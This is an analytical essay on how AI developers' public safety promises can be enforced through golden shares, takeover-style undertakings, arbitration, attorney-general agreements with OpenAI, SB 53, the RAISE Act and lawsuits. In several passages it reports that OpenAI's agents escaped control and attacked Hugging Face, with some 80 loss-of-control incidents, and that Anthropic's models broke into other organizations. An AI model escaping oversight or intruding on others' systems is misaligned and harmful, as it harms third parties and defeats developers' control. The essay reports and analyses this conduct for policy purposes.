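Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge warned that a government with shares in AI companies might be less willing to enforce safety rules that lowered the shares' value, as The Next Web reported. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies, and Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) argues that this has made the government slower to act on the climate without making the companies any greener. Both arguments support a special share that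 carries a veto but no right to profits.

Political capture is harder to avoid. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. If the president had held a golden share covering the release of new models, he could have offered to approve the next one in return. He would then have been using a share meant to enforce the company's safety promises to make it break two of them. Governments can already apply some of this pressure. In June 2026 OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, and Anthropic suspended access to its most advanced models because of a government order, according to the Reuters report carried by CTV News. The government held no share in either company. A golden share would also give it a permanent power to block releases without having to justify its decision under any particular law.

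A private holder would face less political pressure but more pressure from the developer. At $33 million a day, Ardley could afford to be generous to whoever held its share. A holder might also refuse everything, since it couldn't be blamed for a disaster caused by a model it had blocked. The developer's rivals would release their models anyway. As a remedy, the Belgian rules suggest giving the holder a fixed period to decide and making it publish its reasons.

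The most likely failure is probably a holder who never uses the veto, and a second holder would help. If each holder would approve one dangerous release in five, and their mistakes were unrelated, requiring consent from both would let Ardley make only one dangerous release in 25. But if each also wrongly refused one safe release in ten, Ardley would lose 19 percent of its safe releases instead of 10 percent. A developer would reasonably ask for a right of appeal to an arbitrator before accepting a second holder.

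The holder could also follow a simpler rule, as the Purpose Foundation does. Ardley's charter could forbid the release of any new model that a named evaluator had not certified, and make the holder's only job to refuse releases without a certificate. The holder would need no knowledge of AI and would have very little discretion that anyone could buy. The evaluator would make the difficult judgment, so the charter would also have to stop Ardley from replacing the evaluator after a refusal.

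## Giving courts, attorneys general and regulators the power to enforce

If Ardley replaced its evaluator after a refusal, someone with standing, the legal right to bring the claim, would still have to take the company to court. The court would also need a remedy serious enough that Ardley couldn't ignore it. Two foreign buyers of British companies made similar promises about jobs to the same regulator, but only the later buyer's promise was enforceable.

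### Kraft's factory and SoftBank's headcount

Cadbury, the chocolate maker, had planned since 2007 to close its Somerdale factory near Bristol and move the work to Poland. When the American food company Kraft bid for Cadbury in September 2009, it said it believed it could keep Somerdale open. Kraft won control on February 2, 2010, and a week later it announced that Somerdale would close, with the loss of around 400 jobs.

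The Takeover Panel, which polices British takeovers, accepted that Kraft had been sincere but found that it had no reasonable basis for its belief, because it didn't know how far Cadbury's move to Poland had progressed. The only penalty was public criticism of Kraft and its bank, Lazard. Everyone could see the breach, so p was 1, but the stake was only a few days of bad publicity.

The Panel tightened its rules in 2011 and again after the drugmaker Pfizer bid for AstraZeneca in 2014. Pfizer had made a five-year promise that it could drop if circumstances changed significantly. Since 2015 a bidder has had to choose between a statement of intention, which must be accurate and rest on reasonable grounds when made, and a post-offer undertaking, which binds the bidder. An undertaking has to be precise enough for an outsider to judge, and the bidder must list any exceptions in advance. The Panel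 can demand progress reports, appoint a supervisor and ask a court to order compliance.

SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, was the first bidder to give undertakings under these rules, when it agreed to buy the chip designer Arm for £24.3 billion in 2016. It had to keep Arm's headquarters in Cambridge for five years and, in that time, at least double Arm's staff in Britain and employ more people abroad. Arm had roughly 1,750 British staff at the time of the sale and about 3,500 when the undertakings ended in September 2021, so SoftBank met its target.

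Arm was growing anyway, so the promise was probably easy to keep for much of that time. Six months after the promise expired, Arm announced it would cut 12 to 15 percent of its staff, mostly in Britain and the United States. The cuts also followed the collapse of SoftBank's plan to sell Arm to Nvidia, so the end of the undertakings may not explain the timing.

An undertaking also protects only what its text covers. Melrose, which buys and resells manufacturers, gave undertakings about research spending when it took over the engineering group GKN in 2018, but none about keeping factories open. In 2021 it announced that it would close a GKN plant in Birmingham with more than 500 workers.

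### Unions that could take brands to arbitration

In April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building full of garment factories near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Auditors working for Western brands had visited factories in the building but had not reported that it was unsafe. Within weeks, clothing brands and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh.

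More than 200 brands eventually joined the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. They paid for independent inspectors, who published their findings on about 1,600 factories. Each brand promised to require its suppliers to make the necessary repairs, to ensure that the suppliers could afford them, and to stop buying from any that refused. Disputes went first to a committee of brands and unions with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. Either side could then take the dispute to arbitration, and courts in most countries will enforce an arbitrator's award.

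The unions used this right in 2016 against two brands they accused of letting suppliers miss repair deadlines. The brands argued that the claims were premature, but the arbitrators let the cases proceed in September 2017, and both brands settled within about four months. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, including $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories. The brands' names stayed secret, so neither suffered much public embarrassment.

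The unions were good enforcers because their members' lives were at risk and the unions didn't depend on the brands for money. They had also signed the agreement, so nobody could dispute their standing to enforce it. Tolland's patients have no such body, but a patients' association could enforce the clinics' contract if it signed it.

By the Accord's own count, suppliers had fixed about 85 percent of the hazards found in the first inspections by mid-2018, many of them long after the original deadlines. A rival program that Walmart, Gap and other North American companies set up without union signatories reported 93 percent at the end of that year, though it covered fewer factories. Both programs threatened to cut off suppliers that didn't make repairs, so that threat may have mattered more than arbitration. In a randomized trial with 84 factories supplying the rival program's members, the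 economist Laura Boudreau found that pressure from buyers made factories follow the law on safety committees more closely and modestly improved safety.

In 2017 a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a factory covered by the Accord, and killed 13 people. The Accord's inspectors had checked wiring, fire exits and the building's structure, but their inspections didn't cover boilers.

### Who can sue

When an AI developer makes a promise to the public, usually no organization like IndustriALL has signed it, so who can enforce it depends mostly on the developer's legal form.

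In a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), only shareholders can sue to make the directors weigh the public benefit, and only if they hold enough stock. The threshold is 2 percent of the shares, or $2 million worth if the company is listed and that is less. OpenAI is unlisted, and at its early 2026 valuation of $852 billion, 2 percent would have cost $17 billion. Anthropic's listing in November lowered its threshold to $2 million worth of stock, about 24,000 shares at the offer price, which an advocacy group could buy.

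The suit would be hard to win. Directors satisfy the law if they have no personal conflict and make an informed decision that a sensible person could approve. A shareholder who succeeded in delaying a valuable model would also usually lower the value of their own shares.

For a charity, the state attorney general is the usual enforcer. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Beneficiaries normally can't sue, and they can't force the attorney general to sue. Elon Musk named California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in his suit against OpenAI, and Bonta asked the judge to dismiss him from the case, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025).

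Members of the public rarely have standing to sue. California's unfair competition law lets a private person sue only after losing money or property, and a private suit over a public nuisance requires a special injury. Hugging Face could sue over an attack on its servers, but a safety promise is meant to work before anyone is hurt. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported that a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies on November 12, 2026, to halt the development of new models. The companies will probably challenge the groups' standing before anyone argues about the danger.

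### The case that came too late

Musk had a better claim to standing than most outsiders because he had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years. He argued that the money was for charitable purposes, and that Altman and Greg Brockman had enriched themselves by turning a nonprofit into a business. He accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal.

After a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed his claims on May 18, 2026. The cutoff dates for his three claims were August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Any harm to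 Musk had come before those dates.

The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promise. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The appeal reported that summer was in a different case, in which his company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled on any appeal in the charity case by late November.

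Time limits on lawsuits help protect third parties. By 2026 investors had put tens of billions of dollars into OpenAI, and a court that unwound its structure would have hurt many people who had promised Musk nothing. Two law professors testified that the for-profit arm had served the nonprofit well, and one of them, John Coates of Harvard, estimated that it had created around $200 billion in value.

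But time limits on lawsuits favor an organization that abandons a promise gradually. OpenAI set up its for-profit company in 2019, took Microsoft's money the same year and loosened its terms step by step. A donor would have seemed paranoid suing at the first step but could miss the deadline by waiting for proof. Whoever drafts the promise can reduce this problem by requiring the organization to confirm in writing every year that it is keeping it, so that each false confirmation gives the other side a new claim. Attorneys general also have more time to sue, and California allows them ten years for most actions over charitable assets.

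Musk also runs a competitor to OpenAI, whose lawyer called the suit an attempt to sabotage a rival. Few people without a business interest in a case like this could afford to bring it. A rival's motives make its evidence easier for a jury and the public to discount, even when the evidence is right.

### What two attorneys general got from OpenAI

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan for a public benefit corporation to run its business while its nonprofit paid for charitable work in health care, education and science. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review in October 2024 and later hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could have gone to court to stop the plan. After they pressed OpenAI, it agreed in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control, and that October both allowed a revised plan to go ahead on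 conditions.

The table follows the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), in which Not For Private Gain compared the structures. The coalition included a former OpenAI employee and had campaigned against the original plan.

| | Before October 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
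| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | None | Appoints directors and can block unsafe releases |
| Attorneys general's oversight | Yes, through the nonprofit | None | Over the nonprofit's powers and the agreed conditions |
| Nonprofit decides what happens to AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2 percent, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly 9 to 19 percent | 26 percent, plus a right to more shares |

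California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the conditions that OpenAI signed with Bonta. The main ones are:

- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission and not shareholders' money.
- The nonprofit's safety committee keeps its power to demand safeguards or halt a release.
- The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board, and within a year one more director had to serve only on the nonprofit's.
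- The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights for its special shares or a move out of California.
- Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter, and the company must report publicly each year on its mission.

Delaware's conditions are nearly the same. Both states also addressed the Charter, in which OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to AGI. Delaware's attorney general said the company would use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission, while the California text only obliges OpenAI to publish the Charter. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the promise, which is not in the certificate of incorporation, would bind the company only if it were.

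#### Remedies and gaps

The agreement sets no fine. Disputes go to the superior court in San Francisco, where a judge could presumably order OpenAI to comply. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent, and nobody else gained a right to enforce it. The attorney general also keeps his ordinary power over charities, so he could sue the nonprofit's directors if, for example, they let a dangerous model go on sale for commercial reasons.

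Once the nonprofit has given the attorney general 21 days' notice of a change, it can go ahead unless he has persuaded a judge to stop it. But the 21 days don't begin until the notice is complete, and he can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, so OpenAI would struggle to rush a change through.

Some of the gaps are serious. The nonprofit's control lasts only while it holds its Class N shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up. The resolution that defines the safety committee's powers dates from September 2024 and was unpublished when the Not For Private Gain coalition wrote. Two-thirds of shareholders can also dismiss up to a third of the company's directors in any year. The coalition also worried about the nonprofit's right to extra shares. The nonprofit gets them only if OpenAI's share price rises tenfold within 15 years, which gives the body that can halt releases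 a reason to want fast growth.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told CalMatters (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025) that the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the safety committee, but he was describing the committee's powers rather than the nonprofit's record of using them.

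#### One year later

Critics of the restructuring published an *OpenAI Report Card* for its first anniversary. They concede that OpenAI met the requirement for a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board by appointing Paul Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. But two directors who joined in July sit on both boards, so nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still owe duties to the company as well. The report card also lists deals with firms in which OpenAI's leaders own stakes, including a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, signed about two months after the agreement.

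Other charges in the report card are weaker. It accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*, that change appeared in a tax form covering 2024, before the agreement existed. The agreement protects the mission as written in a separate text, the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. The critics also write that OpenAI must staff and fund the safety committee properly, but the agreement contains no such duty. It does require the company to give the nonprofit the services it reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board has the final say on what those are. It is still fair to ask whether a few part-time directors can supervise a company of thousands.

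In its defense, OpenAI mostly cites what it did after the Hugging Face attack. It published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and said it would keep working constructively with Bonta's office. Neither attorney general appears to have accused it of breaching the agreement. But in November 2026 Bonta sued the company and its foundation under other laws, which suggests that quarterly meetings hadn't satisfied him.

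### Laws that make safety frameworks binding

Unlike OpenAI's agreement, California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to every developer that trains models using more than a set amount of computing and has more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They can't make materially misleading statements about these risks or about following their framework, and they can't punish employees who report serious dangers. Only the attorney general can seek fines, which are capped at $1 million per violation.

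The law leaves the content of the framework almost entirely to the developer, who can weaken it at any time by publishing the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. So Anthropic's rewrite of its promise to pause would have been legal if the company followed that procedure. OpenAI's reply that its text was "ambiguous" suggests that a vague framework is also hard to violate. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) reports that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after the industry lobbied against them.

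OpenAI had opposed California's SB 53. In August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI wrote that the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It wanted changes including shutdown controls and independent audits. Bad publicity probably helped to change its mind, but a company also loses less by obeying a rule that binds its competitors than by keeping a promise alone.

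New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so no developer can have violated it yet. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report incidents within 72 hours. The legislature passed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the version Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign cut these maximums to $1 million and $3 million.

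The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can use a much older law, which bans deceptive business practices. If a company falsely tells customers that it tests its models in secure conditions, the statement can be illegal. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It must first get an order against the company, and each violation of that order can then cost about $53,000. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 after breaking privacy promises to its users. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating the order, about 9 percent of the previous year's revenue, and its share price rose when the size of the fine leaked.

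A company can avoid liability under deception law by promising less. SB 53 partly prevents this by requiring large developers to publish a framework.

### What the fines would do to Ardley

Ardley would gain $6 billion by releasing its model without clearance, and it would need a bond of $8 billion if it faced no fines. The next table shows how much each legal penalty would reduce that bond if Ardley had a 50 percent chance of having to pay the penalty.

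| Penalty | Amount | Bond still needed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $7.999 billion |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | $7.997 billion |
| European Union's AI Act, 3 percent of worldwide sales (if Ardley sold $68 billion a year) | $2 billion | $6 billion |
| Court takes back the whole gain | $6 billion | $2 billion |
| Ardley's model off the market for eight months | About $8 billion | None |

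At $33 million a day, Ardley would earn back the California fine in under an hour. Even a court that took away everything Ardley gained from the breach wouldn't quite deter it, because half the time nobody would prove the breach and Ardley would keep the money. Its expected loss, including lost customers, would be $5 billion, against a gain of $6 billion.

SB 53 probably does more through its reporting rules than through its fines. If incident reports and whistleblower protections raised the chance of proving a breach from 50 to 80 percent, the bond Ardley needs would fall from $8 billion to $3.5 billion. A $1 million fine would have to apply 4,500 times to reduce the bond by the same amount.

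California's unfair competition law, which Bonta used against OpenAI, allows $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. If it counted each of the roughly 80 incidents in which OpenAI says it lost control of its agents, the two defendants would together owe about $400,000. If it counted every misleading message that reached a Californian, the total could be far larger. In 2022, an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson in a case over pelvic implants, counting more than 100,000 misleading brochures and other communications. Ardley would need 3.2 million violations to reach $8 billion.

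### Investigations and lawsuits so far

No regulator appears to have fined an AI developer for breaking its own safety framework. The public investigations and suits most relevant to developers' promises came after the promises, and most are about OpenAI. The entries below also draw on Stan's *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (2026); the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*; the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026); and the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

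| Date | Who acted | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | FTC | OpenAI's handling of data and false statements by ChatGPT | No public case |
| January 2026 | California | Sexual images of real people made with xAI's Grok | Investigation |
| 2026 | House Oversight Committee | Altman's stakes in OpenAI's business partners | Investigation |
| June 2026 | 42 state attorneys general | OpenAI's treatment of users, their data and children | Investigation, with a New York subpoena |
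| 2026 | At least eight states, Florida first | Harm to ChatGPT users and deceptive claims of safety | Lawsuits |
| September 2026 | Senator Josh Hawley | Hugging Face attack | Investigation |
| October 14, 2026 | FTC | Safety incidents and safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic | Formal demands for documents |
| November 12, 2026 | Advocacy groups | New models at five AI companies | Lawsuit |
| November 16, 2026 | California | OpenAI's testing of dangerous models | Lawsuit |

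California's suit against OpenAI comes closest so far to testing whether a court will enforce a developer's public safety assurances. Attorney General Bonta opened an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and sent a subpoena around the end of the month. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Department of Justice argues that OpenAI told the public it ran experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it removed safeguards from its test models and missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

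The state claims that OpenAI's statements and conduct broke the unfair competition law and that its testing was a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers a whole community. In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta blames an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety". He wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices, make it give up profits and impose penalties, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

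OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had found. The complaint is reasonable, since Anthropic's models had also broken into other organizations. But it is a better defense against the nuisance claim than against the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI told people about its own precautions. No court has ruled on either claim.

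The suit also bears on p. Bonta's office complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has shared information openly. If the case survives, the court can order OpenAI to hand over internal documents, which the METR investigators could only request. That power may matter more than the $2,500 fines.

### An enforcer with other interests

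An attorney general decides which cases to bring and has to consider more than a developer's promises. According to the Los Angeles Times, California companies attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The opening pages of OpenAI's agreement with Bonta focus on jobs and tax revenue, and its first condition is that OpenAI keep its headquarters in California. Bonta sued anyway, which is decent evidence that these interests didn't control him, but his successors will face the same conflict.

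States may also lose some of this power. According to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, and Bonta's office has opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI. Congress could override SB 53 and the RAISE Act, though older laws on fraud and charities would be harder to override. The FTC is vulnerable because it answers to a president who has promised never to "stifle" AI.

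A developer that wanted its promise to outlast such changes could give more than one enforcer the right to act. It could sign the promise with an independent body, as the clothing brands did with the unions, and let that body demand arbitration if the attorney general did nothing. The contract could specify that, after a breach, the developer must withdraw the model until the evaluator clears it. The arbitrator would then need to decide only whether the evaluator had signed off.
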